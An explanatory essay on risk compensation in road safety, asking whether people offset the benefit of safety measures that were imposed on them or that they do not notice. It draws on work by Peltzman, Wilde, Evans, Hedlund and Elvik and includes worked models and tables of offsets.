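# Whether Risk Compensation Cancels the Gains from Safety Measures People Did Not Choose or Do Not Notice

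## What risk compensation means, and what counts as imposed or unnoticed

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to behave less carefully when they are, or feel, better protected. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a cyclist in a helmet may ride faster. The extra risk can offset some of the protection, and in principle all of it, so the idea matters to anyone who writes safety rules or evaluates them. Most of the research concerns road traffic. The economist Sam Peltzman, in 1975, and the psychologist Gerald Wilde, in 1982, argued that changed behaviour could cancel most or all of the benefit of a road safety measure, and researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since.

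In *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?*, a study of rented scooters in South Korea, Choi, Yoo and Lee (2026) write that risk compensation is "unlikely when the intervention is involuntary and non-salient". A measure is involuntary, or imposed, if the protected person did not choose it and cannot easily refuse it. It is non-salient, or unnoticed, if the person does not see it, feel it or have it in mind while acting.

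They cite two earlier works for this, but the fit is loose. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) studied American laws that require people to wear seat belts. People notice when they buckle a belt, so the results bear only on "involuntary." The other work, a lecture by James Hedlund that surveys the whole field of risk compensation, treats noticing a measure and being free to respond to it as separate conditions. Whether the two adjectives belong together remains open, so it helps to define the terms first.

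### Neighbouring terms

Behavioural adaptation, the wider term, covers any change in users' behaviour that follows a safety measure, whether the change adds to the measure's benefit or reduces it. In the literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) points out that in practice researchers mostly mean changes that reduce the benefit.

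Risk homeostasis is a theory about why people compensate. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argues that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept, which he calls its target risk. In his theory, people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to that level. A researcher can find compensation without finding homeostasis, because compensation is a behaviour and homeostasis is a mental mechanism that might produce it. The 2023 study *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* therefore tests separately whether people stand nearer to someone in a mask and whether they do so to restore a preferred level of perceived risk. Measuring distance cannot answer the second question, which is about what people feel.

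Moral hazard, a term from the economics of insurance, is the effect of being insured on the care a person takes when the insurer cannot observe that care. Economists distinguish ex ante moral hazard, which is taking fewer precautions before a loss, from ex post moral hazard, which is being more ready to file a claim afterwards. Only the ex ante kind can cause accidents, so Vrolix sets the other aside. Some writers use "moral hazard" and "risk compensation" interchangeably, as in *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, an article about detecting illness from web searches. But an insured driver passes a cost to the insurer, while a belted driver who speeds up can still be injured himself. The two ideas are most alike when the person who grows careless is protected and the person he hits is not.

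### Measuring the loss

To say how much of a benefit disappears, one needs two quantities. The engineering effect is the reduction in harm that would follow if nobody changed behaviour. The realised effect is the reduction that occurs once behaviour has adjusted. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, connects them with a single number, f, which he calls the feedback parameter:

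realised effect = (1 + f) × engineering effect

Suppose 100 people a year die on a road network, and engineers expect a new measure to cut deaths by 20%, to 80. But deaths fall only to 85, a cut of 15%. Then 15 = (1 + f) × 20, so 1 + f = 0.75 and f = −0.25. The offset, the share of the engineering effect lost to changed behaviour, is 25%, or five of the 20 lives the engineers expected to save. Whenever f lies between −1 and 0, the offset is f without its minus sign.

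| Value of f | What users' reactions do to the benefit | What a 20% engineering effect becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Add to it | 22%, if f = 0.1 |
| 0 | Leave it unchanged | 20% |
| Between −1 and 0 | Reduce it | 15%, if f = −0.25 |
| −1 | Cancel it | 0% |
| Below −1 | Outweigh it, so that harm rises | −10%, if f = −1.5 |

Risk compensation by itself implies only that f is below zero, while risk homeostasis implies that f = −1 in the long run for any measure that does not change target risk.

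Evans sorted 24 comparisons from the traffic literature into these ranges, usually without putting an exact figure on f, because the data were too uncertain. An experiment he ran with Herman allows a rough figure. Drivers sat in a stationary car, whose acceleration the experimenters could restrict, and chose the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. With full acceleration, they would have had 0.50 seconds more safety margin if they had accepted the same gaps, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They gave up about three quarters of the extra margin, so f is roughly −0.74 if safety is measured in seconds of margin. Measuring it in crashes might give a different figure.

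Painted pedestrian crossings are the example of f below −1. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans attributes this to the paint giving pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. In 1974, casualties seem to have fallen even on American roads that the new national limit of 55 miles per hour did not affect, which would put f above zero. But so much else changed at the same time that Evans would not confidently credit the limit. He also suggests that fastening a seat belt could push f above zero by reminding the driver that crashes happen.

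A value of −1 is hard to establish. Evans assigns it to driver education and compulsory vehicle inspection because many studies had looked for a benefit and found none, but he concedes that no study can show an effect to be exactly zero. Accident statistics also cannot distinguish a fully offset measure from a useless one. If a driving course never taught anything useful, its engineering effect was zero to begin with, and the formula becomes 0 = (1 + f) × 0, which is true for any value of f.

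A milder form of this problem affects every estimate of f. Suppose the engineers in the worked case forecast that the measure would save 20% of lives, but it could never have saved more than 15%. The calculation would still give f = −0.25, even though no driver changed how they drove. A shortfall is evidence of compensation only to the extent that the forecast was accurate. The value of f also depends on which outcome is measured. In a study that Evans cites, new traffic signals changed the types of crashes at junctions but not the total number, so f is −1 for crashes but might be different for deaths.

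Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" because he thought it covered too little of the range of behavioural responses and presupposed an explanation that no one had yet demonstrated. His alternative, "human behaviour feedback", avoids both problems, but "risk compensation" is still useful for the narrower concern that protection makes people careless.

### Three ways of being imposed

An "involuntary" safety measure may be one that a manufacturer fits without asking the buyer, such as an airbag or, in one of Hedlund's examples, a childproof cap on a medicine bottle. It may also be one that the law compels people to use, such as a seat belt in a car or a hard hat on a building site. People have to fasten a seat belt on every trip, but they do nothing to use an airbag and may never think about it.

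A measure may also limit behaviour directly. The software in South Korean rental scooters limits the motor so that riders cannot exceed 25 km/h. Riders therefore cannot compensate by going faster than that. They could still compensate through behaviour the software does not limit, such as how sharply they accelerate and brake, which Choi and colleagues set out to measure.

These differences matter because only the cap itself gives a reason to expect no compensation. One of Hedlund's rules, in Vrolix's summary, is that road users will not compensate where someone tightly controls their behaviour. The rule concerns whether drivers are able to compensate, and drivers with a compulsory belt or an airbag they did not ask for can still speed up. If they do not respond to those measures, there must be another explanation, perhaps that they do not notice them or do not want to drive any faster than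 they already do.

### Three ways of going unnoticed

"Non-salient" is just as loose. It may mean that nobody announced the measure, that nobody can see it, or that nobody can feel it working. Evans's example of a measure most road users are unaware of is the side-guard beam, a bar inside a car door that strengthens it against side impacts. A carmaker may advertise the beam, but the driver cannot see it and does not feel it in ordinary driving.

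Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, fall between noticed and unnoticed measures. They are out of sight, and the driver feels them through the pedal only in a hard stop. A telephone survey by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, found that many drivers did not know whether their car had them, and that people often misread the sensation in the pedal.

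Scooter riders picked a speed mode at the start of each trip, and the operator then withdrew the fastest one. The change was imposed, but it is a poor example of an unnoticed measure because riders used to choosing that mode could see that it was gone.

People may also notice a safety measure without consciously recognising it as protection. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) asked people to wear an eye tracker, a device that records where someone is looking, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The experimenters never presented the helmet as safety equipment. The helmet wearers scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, though the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. If the result holds, withholding a measure's purpose is not enough to make it unnoticed. Gamble and Walker suspect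 that the helmet brought safety to mind without the wearers being aware of it, but they could feel it on their heads, whereas a beam inside a car door gives no such cue.

People can also notice a measure's results without noticing the measure itself. In Wilde's theory, as described in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), people's sense of danger rises and falls with the accident rate around them, so a hidden improvement could eventually lead them to take more risks. Evans thinks this effect must be tiny, because few drivers study casualty figures and few would notice that slightly fewer of their acquaintances were getting hurt.

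### The four combinations

Because a measure can be imposed without being unnoticed, and the reverse, there are four cases to consider.

| | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Imposed** | A seat belt that the law compels a driver to wear | A side-guard beam in a car door |
| **Chosen** | A helmet that a cyclist buys and puts on | An optional safety feature that the owner has forgotten |

The claim about measures people neither choose nor notice concerns protections such as the side-guard beam. Evidence from seat belts tests whether compulsion is enough by itself, since people know the belt is there. Evidence from optional safety features that people chose and then forgot would test whether inattention is enough by itself, but it is by far the scarcest of the four kinds of evidence.

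Forgetting of this kind seems to be common. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars that, according to a published catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed, and lane keeping assistance, which helps hold the car in its lane, as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% wrongly believed it lacked lane keeping assistance. These owners do not fit the table exactly, because they had not picked the features as extras. Such features are also an imperfect test, because a driver who never switches on cruise control gets no protection from it and so has nothing to compensate for. Anti-lock brakes are a better example, because they work whether or not the owner remembers paying for them.

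### What the measure does, and who has it

Independently of the table's categories, safety measures can be crash-preventing, like better brakes, which make an accident less likely, or injury-reducing, like airbags, which make it less harmful. Many researchers expect more compensation for crash-preventing measures. Vrolix traces the argument to Lund and O'Neill in 1986, who reasoned that drivers feel better brakes at once and can adjust to them, while an airbag gives no feedback on an ordinary drive. Evans adds a point from criminology, that the likelihood of something unpleasant influences people more than its severity. He argues that the prospect of a $20 fine restrains speed more than the risk of death does, because death on any given trip is so improbable. He allows that extreme severity would still affect behavior, since people would drive a car full of dynamite very gently.

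The crash-preventing measures people respond to are usually also ones they can feel. Evans states that no safety change invisible to road users had ever produced a measurable response. But his standard example, the side-guard beam, is both invisible and injury-reducing, and either property could explain why drivers ignore it. Separating the two explanations requires measures with only one of these properties, such as a seat belt, which reduces injury but which the wearer feels all the time, or anti-lock brakes, which are meant to prevent crashes, in the car of someone who does not know they are there. A speed cap is both crash-preventing and injury-reducing, since a slower scooter is less likely to crash and does less damage when it does.

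Selection, meaning a difference between protected and unprotected people that existed before the protection, can look like any of these effects. Evans notes that Americans with a national racing licence had more crashes on public roads than comparable drivers. Perhaps their training made them overconfident, or perhaps reckless people apply for racing licences and would have crashed even more without the training. He raises the same doubt about German insurance data in which cars with anti-lock brakes had higher crash rates than similar cars without them, because riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy the brakes.

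Selection can bias estimates of a safety measure's effect in either direction. Cohen and Einav note that cautious people are more likely to obey a seat-belt law, which makes belts look more effective than they are, but that people are also more likely to buckle up when they think a crash is likely, which makes belts look less effective. Most of this problem goes away when a measure reaches everyone at once, but all of it remains when people buy the measure for themselves. So if people who buy helmets take more risks than people who have protection forced on them, that alone does not show that choosing a helmet changed how anyone rides.

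## Why safer equipment might lead people to take more risk

Long before Peltzman and Wilde developed their theories, writers on traffic suspected that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risk. In a passage from 1938 that Vrolix quotes, Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car now stops and keeps only the same relative margin as before. Smeed agreed in 1949 that improvements tend to have some such effect, but saw no reason why it should always cancel the benefit exactly. The later theories differ on this point, since Peltzman's allows an offset of any size while Wilde's requires a complete one.

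### Protection as a price cut

Peltzman treated risky driving like a good that people buy. He called it driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and anything else that lets a driver get more out of a trip by accepting more danger. In the diagram that Vrolix adapts from Peltzman's 1975 paper, the chance of death rises in a straight line with intensity, and better protection makes the line flatter. A driver who keeps the same intensity moves straight down to the new line and gets the full benefit of the engineering. But Peltzman assumes that people choose more intensity when it adds less danger, just as they buy more of most goods when the price falls. The driver therefore moves some way up the new line and loses part of the gain.

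The model does not determine how much drivers increase their intensity. Suppose protection cuts the risk attached to each unit of intensity by 20%. If drivers respond with 10% more intensity, their risk is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of its original level. It has fallen by 12% instead of 20%, so the offset is 40%. If they respond with 25% more, 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and their risk is unchanged. Peltzman concluded that the actual offset had been about complete, but he based this on American death rates, not on the model alone.

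Intensity can also take forms that speed measurements would not detect. Orr, whom Vrolix cites, included letting small children stand on the front seat, being more willing to let teenagers drive, and driving in bad weather or while tired or drunk.

A later version of the model, by Dulisse, is more reassuring. In it, a person chooses between safety and other goods, and a safety device adds safety without changing how much of it they must give up to get more of the other goods. They normally give up part of the added safety and keep the rest, so they end up safer than before. In Peltzman's version, the device also reduces how much safety a driver loses with each increase in speed. This gives the driver a further reason to speed up, so the driver may not end up safer.

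Neither version depends on who chose the device. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) thought it plausible that the American standards had reduced the cost of an accident more than the market would have, and that drivers were responding to this. On that view, compulsion could enlarge the offset, since people who would not have paid for so much protection have more reason to trade some of it away. In a recent Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he argues that a regulation stops people from doing something they want to do but doesn't remove their reason for wanting to. He also calls his 1975 study "primitive" and maintains that his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases but accept the basic theory.

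### A worked example

Consider a driver who chooses only a speed, v. Driving faster saves time, so the time cost of the trip is c/v, where c reflects how much the driver values time. It also raises the expected harm from crashes, which in this example grows with the square of speed, kv². The driver picks the speed that minimises the total:

c/v + kv²

At the best speed, the value of the time saved by going slightly faster equals the harm added, so c/v² = 2kv, or v³ = c/(2k).

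Now suppose protection cuts k by 20%. The best speed is multiplied by the cube root of 1/0.8, or 1.077, so the driver goes 7.7% faster. Expected harm becomes 0.8 × 1.077² = 0.928 of its old value. It falls by 7.2% instead of 20%, so the extra speed offsets 64% of the safety gain. Travel time also falls by 7.2%, so in percentage terms the driver gains equally in safety and in time.

Pedestrians get none of the protection, so if the harm to them also grows with v², it rises by 16%. Where 80 of every 100 people killed on the roads are drivers and 20 are pedestrians, driver deaths would fall to about 74 and pedestrian deaths would rise to about 23. Engineers would have expected the measure to save 16 lives, but it would save between two and three. If pedestrians made up more than about 31% of deaths to begin with, total deaths would rise. These figures assume that pedestrians do not respond,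 although they might well take more care around faster traffic. The figures also apply only to measures that protect people inside the car. Better brakes that cut k by 20% for everyone would make pedestrians 7.2% safer, like drivers.

The 64% offset depends on how the driver values speed. Time savings shrink as speed rises. On a 10 km trip, going from 50 to 60 km/h saves two minutes, while going from 100 to 110 km/h saves 33 seconds. If the benefit of speed is instead logarithmic, so that every doubling of speed is worth the same, the driver maximises b ln v − kv², and the best speed satisfies kv² = b/2. Harm is then b/2 whatever the value of k, so the offset is complete. If the benefit is linear, so that each extra km/h is worth as much as the last, the best speed is b/(2k), and harm rises by 25%.

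| What limits the driver's speed, apart from harm | Rise in speed | Driver's expected harm | Offset | Harm to an unprotected pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap the driver has already reached | 0% | Falls 20% | 0% | Unchanged |
| Shrinking time savings (c/v) | 7.7% | Falls 7.2% | 64% | Rises 16% |
| A logarithmic benefit | 11.8% | Unchanged | 100% | Rises 25% |
| Nothing: a linear benefit | 25% | Rises 25% | 225% | Rises 56% |

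In all three uncapped cases, the value of an extra km/h is proportional to 1/vˢ, and the driver's harm is proportional to k raised to the power (s − 1)/(s + 1). Here s is 2 for time savings, 1 for the logarithmic benefit and 0 for the linear benefit. The faster the value of extra speed falls as speed rises, the larger s is and the smaller the offset. Even with a linear benefit, the driver is not making a mistake, because he gains more from the additional speed than he loses from the additional harm.

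The example also shows that a researcher could easily misread a rise in speed. The driver's choice depends only on the ratio of c to k, so a driver whose time becomes 25% more valuable speeds up by the same 7.7% without any new protection. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarises Peltzman's own theory as making driving intensity depend on the desire to earn more as well as on the expected cost of a crash. If wages and safety standards rise together, faster driving may have nothing to do with the standards.

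Economists have studied speed-choice models of this kind since O'Neill published one in 1977. Evans says the hypothetical rational driver in these models always keeps part of the safety gain, but the table shows that this depends on the assumed benefit of speed. He mainly objects that the models give far too much weight to saving time. He sees people amble to their cars after work and doubts that they then weigh a few seconds against the risk of death. He also cites an August survey in Kuwait, in which 30% of car occupants were driving around just to keep cool in the air conditioning. This is a good objection to the c/v term but a weaker one to the idea of a trade-off, since people who drive fast for pleasure are also trading safety for something. If the pleasure of speed fades more slowly than the time savings do, their offset would be larger than 64%.

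### When the offset exceeds 100%

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* works out the general conditions under which extra safety leads to more accidents. Its running example is a laboratory deciding how capable an AI system to deploy, but the model applies to anyone who gains from using something that could cause a disaster.

Let x be the benefit the user gets if nothing goes wrong, which increases with how intensively he uses the system. Let S be the system's safety, and let the probability of avoiding an accident be e^(−x/S). An accident is worth 0 to the user, and not using the system at all is worth h. The user then maximises:

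(x + h) × e^(−x/S)

The best choice is x = S − h, or no use at all if S is below h.

If h is zero, going without the system is as bad as having the accident. Use then rises in proportion to safety, and the probability of an accident stays at 63% however safe the system becomes. The offset is complete, as in the logarithmic case, because maximising x × e^(−x/S) is the same as maximising ln x − x/S.

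Usually h is positive, because most people would rather do without the system than suffer an accident. Suppose h = 1. When S is 1, nobody uses the system and there are no accidents. When S is 2, the best x is 1 and the probability of an accident is 39%. Doubling S to 4 triples x to 3 and raises the probability to 53%. As safety improves, people move further from the safe option of not using the system. Extra safety makes accidents less likely only if h is negative, meaning that people would rather risk the accident than go without the system.

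Few real activities look like this, because few offer unlimited rewards for taking more risk. Trammell therefore also considers a ceiling on x. If nobody can get more than 3 out of the system, nothing changes up to S = 4, but beyond that users gain nothing by taking more risk. The probability of an accident falls to 26% when S is 10 and to 7% when S is 40. Risk therefore rises with safety at first and then declines. He suggests that air travel followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people did fly, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because a more reckless flight would give passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. He concedes that a sudden stop at the ceiling is unrealistic. The response is more likely to decline gradually.

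The size of the offset therefore depends on how much people are holding back. A racing driver can gain a lot by going slightly faster, so if fear of a crash restrains him at all, it probably restrains him a great deal. An airline passenger has almost nothing to gain from a riskier flight. Trammell places ordinary driving between the two. He expects most real offsets to be partial, because people are often close to the limit and take time to respond.

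Whether a measure encourages risk also depends on the intensity at which it protects people. In the model, safety equipment reduces the expected harm added by greater intensity because it helps most when intensity is high. A measure that mainly protects moderate users does the opposite. An airbag that worked well at 50 km/h but not at all at 150 would give a driver a reason to stay near 50.

### Wilde's feedback loop

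In Peltzman's model, drivers accept whatever level of risk the trade-off produces. Wilde thinks they aim for a particular level, which he calls target risk, and that accidents fall for good only when the target does. His *Safety Incentive Programmes* (2011) collects cases in which rewards seem to have lowered the target. A German company promised its truck and van drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an at-fault accident. Its direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. In California, by contrast, drivers with clean records who received a benefit they had not known about went on to have worse records, which suggests that a reward has to be announced in advance to work. These results also fit Peltzman's model, since driving more intensely makes a driver more likely to lose the bonus. The theories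 disagree about better equipment, which Wilde thinks makes no lasting difference to accidents unless it also changes how much risk people are willing to accept.

His explanation is a loop:

1. Drivers perceive a certain level of risk.
2. They compare it with their target risk.
3. If the two differ, they adjust, for instance by driving faster when the road feels safer than it needs to be.
4. Everyone's adjustments together produce the accident rate.
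5. After a delay, the accident rate affects how risky driving seems, and the loop begins again.

Target risk, the level of risk a person is willing to accept, is set outside the feedback loop that adjusts behaviour. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list four things that set it: the benefits and costs of cautious behaviour, and the benefits and costs of dangerous behaviour. Wilde compares target risk to the setting on a thermostat. A sluggish heating system lets the temperature swing, but only a new setting can change the average. In these terms, a safety device is like better insulation, which makes the heating run less but leaves the room as warm as before.

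The loop applies to more than driving. Wilde imagines a cigarette half as deadly as current ones. In his example, smokers would smoke twice as much and some non-smokers would start. People would then give up other unhealthy habits until total deaths from lifestyle returned to about their original level. Hoyes and colleagues distinguish three ways for road users to return to their target level of risk. They can drive differently, switch to another form of transport (as when a motorcyclist takes the train in bad weather), or stay at home.

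### Objections and replies

Evans thinks accident data refute the theory that people keep their risk at a constant target. Deaths per mile on one class of American rural road were more than nine times as high as on urban Interstates, and the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times the rate in 1988. He argues that such gaps could not exist if the theory were true. Risk also rises sharply at every junction within a single trip, and a driver cannot even it out, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising.

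Wilde replies that deaths per mile are the wrong measure. His theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per person, and he accepts that better cars and roads can reduce accidents per mile. If people travel further because roads are safer, the rate per mile can fall while the rate per person stays the same. He adds that the rate per person showed no downward trend over the twentieth century once he allowed for periods of high unemployment.

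The rural roads and the urban Interstates also differ in deaths per hour, unless Interstate traffic moves more than nine times as fast. Wilde can answer that the theory is about averages over a whole population, so individual roads may differ. The comparison over time is harder for him to explain. He holds that target risk governs deaths both per head and per hour. But if people spend more hours in traffic than they did in 1921, a steady rate per head means that the rate per hour has fallen.

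Wilde's other answer is that target risk itself changes. His paper *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* links road deaths per head in seven countries to economic upturns and downturns. In his interpretation, people accept more risk when driving brings them more income and pleasure. The link with the economy is well supported. Joksch, whom Evans cites, found that the yearly percentage change in American road deaths was about two thirds of the percentage change in industrial production. But the reason may instead be that people make more leisure trips in good times, and these may be more dangerous than the drive to work.

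Nobody can measure target risk directly, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Vrolix reports this measurement problem as one of the main criticisms of the theory, along with its failure to explain in detail how people set their targets. If accidents fall permanently after a new safety measure, a defender of the theory can say that target risk fell too. Inferring the risk that drivers perceive from their crashes does not help, because, as Evans points out, the theory would then explain crash rates by crash rates.

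In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless debate whether drivers respond to a change in risk after a delay, and whether accidents prevented at one location reappear at another. Wilde cites countries that changed the side of the road they drive on, where accidents fell until drivers realised that the danger was smaller than they had thought. If accidents do move to other locations, a study of the improved location alone would overstate the benefit. But the theory is almost impossible to test if it allows any delay and any displacement.

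Hoyes and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to Wilde, concede that any short-term result is compatible with the theory, because people may at first compensate too little or too much. In their simulator experiment, people compensated too much. Seventy participants drove behind cars travelling at 20 to 30 mph in one condition and 30 to 40 mph in the other. Oncoming traffic moved at the same speed in both, so the faster cars ahead left less time to overtake. Participants made fewer risky overtakes in that condition and had fewer collisions with other vehicles, but they also had less reason to overtake cars that were already moving quickly. They drove faster and closer to the car in front, which does not look cautious. The experiment is decent evidence that people adjust within minutes to a danger they can see, but it gives little reason to think they were aiming at a fixed level of risk.

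### What the theories predict when nobody perceives the change

In Peltzman's model, drivers respond only to the protection they believe they have. Suppose again that a measure cuts k by 20% in the speed example. A driver who doesn't know about it keeps the same speed and gets the full 20% reduction in harm. If he believes the cut is 10%, he speeds up a little and his harm falls by 14%. If he believes it is 40%, he drives 19% faster and his harm rises by 12%. Trammell likewise finds that misperception can shrink or magnify an offset, and he recommends measures that reduce risk by more than people think. The shatterproof windscreen may be one such measure, since according to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* it does not encourage people to drive faster the way better brakes do.

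Evans points out that most of the car standards Peltzman studied were hard for drivers to notice, so drivers were unlikely to change their behavior much in response. This makes Peltzman's conclusion harder to accept.

Wilde's theory implies that drivers will not offset a safety improvement at first but will eventually offset it completely, once they sense that accidents have become rarer. Evans doubts that they would notice, and a rough calculation supports him. If one of a driver's acquaintances is hurt on the road every five years, a 20% reduction in injuries lengthens the interval to a little over six years, and it would take decades to distinguish that change from luck. Wilde allows for a lasting gap between actual and target risk if people consistently misjudge the danger, just as a thermometer that always reads too high keeps a house too cold. If drivers never detect a hidden improvement,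 they will keep overestimating the risk, so the gain could be permanent even under his theory.

Under a rival theory, drivers might compensate even for some hidden measures. In the zero-risk model of Näätänen and Summala, which Evans describes, drivers do not seek any risk. They judge how fast they could take a bend and stay far enough below that speed to feel safe. Each time nothing goes wrong, their speed seems justified, and they tend to go gradually faster until something frightens them. A hidden system that prevented skids would remove some of those frights, so drivers might gradually speed up without knowing it existed. A side-guard beam would have no such effect, because it does nothing until the crash. If this theory is right, hidden measures that reduce injuries keep their benefit more reliably than hidden measures that prevent crashes.

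## Why people might not respond to protection they did not choose or do not notice

A safety measure can make someone less careful only if several things happen in turn. The person has to register a change, feel safer because of it, want to do something riskier and be free to do it. In his 2000 lecture, Hedlund turned a chain like this into four conditions, which he called a compensation index. Vrolix summarises them, as does Masliah, in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*:

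1. Visibility: the person easily notices the measure.
2. Effect: the measure changes how the task feels, the person's attitude or the person's sense of danger. A motorcycle helmet can be uncomfortable, for example, and better brakes make driving easier.
3. Motivation: the person wants something that riskier behaviour would provide.
4. Control: nobody is keeping the person's behaviour tightly in check.

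Hedlund considers compensation unlikely if any one of these conditions fails. A measure that nobody notices is therefore likely to keep its benefit, whether or not anyone imposed it. None of the conditions concerns whether the person chose the measure. Compulsion matters only when it controls behavior tightly enough to leave people no room to adjust, and Hedlund thinks traffic law seldom does this because the police enforce most rules too loosely.

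The Norwegian paper *To what extent can theory account for the findings of road safety* (Elvik, 2002) separates a measure's engineering effect from its behavioural effect and lists five conditions that make a behavioural effect more likely. By 2004 Elvik had six, adapted from work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen. The table applies these conditions to two measures.

| People adapt more when | Side-guard beam in a car door | Better brakes |
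|---|---|---|
| They easily notice the measure | No | Yes |
| They had already adjusted to the danger it reduces | Hardly | Yes, by keeping their distance |
| Its engineering effect is large | Small, as it helps only in side impacts | Larger |
| It prevents crashes rather than injuries | No | Yes |
| A crash would do little material damage | Depends on the vehicle | Depends on the vehicle |
| They gain something by changing their behaviour | A little | Yes, a faster trip |

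The beam and the brakes differ on almost every factor, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Elvik recommends using the factors as a checklist to judge whether a finding makes theoretical sense, and concedes that a stricter test is usually impossible. Elvik (2015) adds that researchers usually cannot predict the nature and strength of behavioural adaptation very precisely.

The second row concerns what people were doing before the measure arrived. Sharp bends raise the accident rate, yet roads with many bends are not much more dangerous overall than straighter ones. Elvik (2022), in *Which is the more important for road safety*, attributes this to drivers slowing down, both in the bends and on the straights between them. He puts the feedback parameter, f, at about −0.7, which means that drivers remove roughly 70% of the extra risk. Suppose a bend would raise crashes from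 100 to 200 if everyone ignored it. With f at −0.7, they rise only to 130. Straightening the road then prevents about 30 crashes instead of 100, because drivers no longer have a reason to slow down. If they had never noticed the danger, they would have had no extra caution to give up when it was removed.

### Feedback from ordinary driving

Drivers get daily feedback on how well their brakes work, but none on their airbags. Lund and O'Neill concluded from this in 1986 that better occupant protection should not change how people drive, and Vrolix reports that their statistical analyses were consistent with that prediction. In 2003, Harless and Hoffer found stronger signs of risk compensation for studded tyres, and for weather and lighting that affect the chance of a crash, than for measures that only reduce injury.

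The argument depends on whether people get feedback about danger, not on whether they notice the equipment. A driver feels a seat belt on every trip, but trips normally end the same way with or without it. Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, finds little evidence of an important response even to highly visible measures if they affect only the outcome of a crash. If he is right, drivers would probably drive the same way even if they could see their cars' side-guard beams.

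People might notice a safety measure and still get no everyday signal that they could drive faster, so "unnoticed" may be a misleading label for measures that keep their benefit. But people can also learn about protection without feeling it work. An owner can read that a car did well in crash tests, believe it and drive faster.

### What drivers believe about their protection

The speed-choice example, in which a driver weighs travel time against expected harm, shows how much such beliefs could matter. The measure cuts the harm at any speed by 20%, but the driver chooses his speed based on how large he believes the cut is. The figures in the last column depend on the same assumptions as before, that pedestrians get no protection and do not change their behaviour.

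| Cut the driver believes in | Driver's speed | Driver's expected harm | Harm to an unprotected pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the measure goes unnoticed | Unchanged | Falls 20% | Unchanged |
| 10%: he notices half of it | Rises 4% | Falls 14% | Rises 7% |
| 20%: he is right | Rises 8% | Falls 7% | Rises 16% |
| 28% | Rises 12% | Unchanged | Rises 25% |
| 40%: he thinks it is twice as good as it is | Rises 19% | Rises 12% | Rises 41% |

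Pedestrians become less safe as soon as the driver believes he has any protection, while he becomes less safe than he started only if he overestimates the protection by a fair margin. If he believes the equipment cuts his harm by 20% when it does nothing, his own harm rises by 16% as well.

Telling this driver the truth about the measure benefits him surprisingly little. If he doesn't know about it, his combined loss from travel time and expected harm falls by 6.7%. If he knows exactly how effective it is, the loss falls by 7.2%, because he can trade some of the safety for time. That extra half a percentage point comes with a 16% rise in the danger to pedestrians. His gain could be larger if the benefit from speed were different, but here informing drivers conflicts with protecting everyone else.

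The AAA Foundation's *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2016) covers technology that takes over tasks drivers used to do themselves. It also predicts that drivers' reactions will depend on their beliefs, specifically on how accurately they understand what the system does. A mistaken belief encourages risk when a driver expects too much of the system, but not when the driver has never heard of it.

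### Testing the claim about invisible changes

Evans stated that no invisible safety change had ever produced a measurable response. This is the most direct support for the idea that people might not respond to protection they do not notice, but it does not rule out responses too small to measure.

Suppose a side-guard beam reduces a driver's total expected harm by 2%, since it helps only in some crashes. Even if every driver knew this and responded as in the speed example, speeds would rise by only 0.7%, or about half a kilometre per hour at 80 km/h. Few roadside studies could detect that, yet it would offset about two thirds of the benefit, so expected harm would fall by 0.7% instead of 2%. A researcher comparing deaths in two periods would need about 45,000 in each to distinguish between those two falls, even if nothing else changed. Hidden measures often have small effects, so the absence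 of a measurable response is weaker evidence than it seems that people did not respond. The better reason to expect no response to the beam is that drivers have no information to respond to.

However, if "invisible" means "unable to influence behaviour", Evans's statement is true by definition. No finding could contradict it, because a measure that changed drivers' behaviour would not count as invisible. Masliah reports that Elvik similarly criticises risk homeostasis for being able to fit any finding.

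Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment cannot settle whether people respond to invisible protection, because critics and defenders of Evans can disagree about what "invisible" means. A critic can count the wearers' extra risk taking as a response to protection they were not explicitly aware of. A defender can reply that the wearers could feel the helmet, so it was never invisible.

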